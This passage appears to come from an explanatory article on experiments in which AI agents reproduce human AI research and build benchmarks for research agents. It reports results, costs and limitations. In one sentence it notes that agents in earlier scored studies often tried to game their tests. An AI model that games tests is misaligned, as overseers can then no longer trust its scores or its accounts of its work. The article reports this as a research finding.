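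The agents failed at deciding what to do with the results. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then settled for less ambitious ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

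Criticism didn't help the agents much. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In the August study, by contrast, a low score reliably led agents to try another method. A reviewer's objection contains more information than a score, but the agent has to decide which objection matters most.

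Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Both agents began with claims that would have made more attractive papers but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. The agents in the scored studies often tried to game the tests. The difference may come partly from the task, since agents have less to gain from cheating when there is no automatic score to exploit. But two papers are too few to show that open-ended research makes agents more honest.

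The team repeated the data-shift task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset to use. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, much of it before it had begun to test a solution at scale, and again produced a paper without a new contribution.

These results may not generalize far. The experiment covered only two questions, and the human authors had spent months on their papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and had co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time or money wouldn't necessarily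 fix.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents with published AI research on a larger scale. When agents generated ideas from earlier literature, the closest idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average for similarity to the human one, and all ideas averaged 0.15. The agents were better at identifying the broad problem than at finding the specific gap or method the human researchers chose. An idea can differ from the published one and still be good, so these scores don't measure quality. But they suggest that the resemblance Kirgis and colleagues saw arose partly because people had supplied the research question.

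### Agents that build benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who built HackBench, also tested whether agents could take over creating benchmarks. They had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for AI research agents. None of these benchmarks measured safety.

The agent decided what to measure, wrote ten tasks with a grading system, and had AI models attempt them. It then revised the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder. A low score can also mean that a task is impossible or the grading is broken, so AI judges checked every version for problems such as leaked answers, and the agent could base the next round only on a version that passed.

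Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave at the start. In one run the agent chose everything itself. In others it received either a single sentence about what to measure, or detailed instructions with a selected set of sources. One of the benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, asks whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether an AI avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in developing the benchmarks, then attempted the best version from each run:

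| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and sources | 84.4 |

Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that a leading model could already solve almost perfectly, so it was nearly useless for measuring progress. Li and colleagues conclude that people are still crucial, especially in coming up with the idea for a benchmark.

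The comparison with the run given no direction is weak evidence for that, because there was only one such run and the agent chose a different subject. The comparisons within each benchmark are better evidence, but the detailed instructions came with selected sources, so we can't tell which helped more. Each benchmark also had only ten tasks, and the six-point difference on Graveyard Bench could easily be due to chance.

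Another experiment isolates the effect of human advice more clearly. Li and colleagues had an agent work for five rounds on SilentTrain Bench, a benchmark in which AI models fix bugs that quietly make training worse. By then progress had stalled, and Muse Spark still scored above 92 on the tasks. The team then split the run into two copies, one that continued alone and one that received three instructions from a person: make the tasks take several hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by testing how the code behaves.

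Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best benchmark from the copy that continued alone and 64.2 on the best from the copy with advice. A model that took no part in the development scored 83.8 and 48.8 on the same two benchmarks. The comparison comes from one split of one run, but both copies had the same subject, sources and earlier work. The August agents gained nothing from human ideas at the start of a search, but here advice made a substantial difference once the agent's own revisions had stopped helping.
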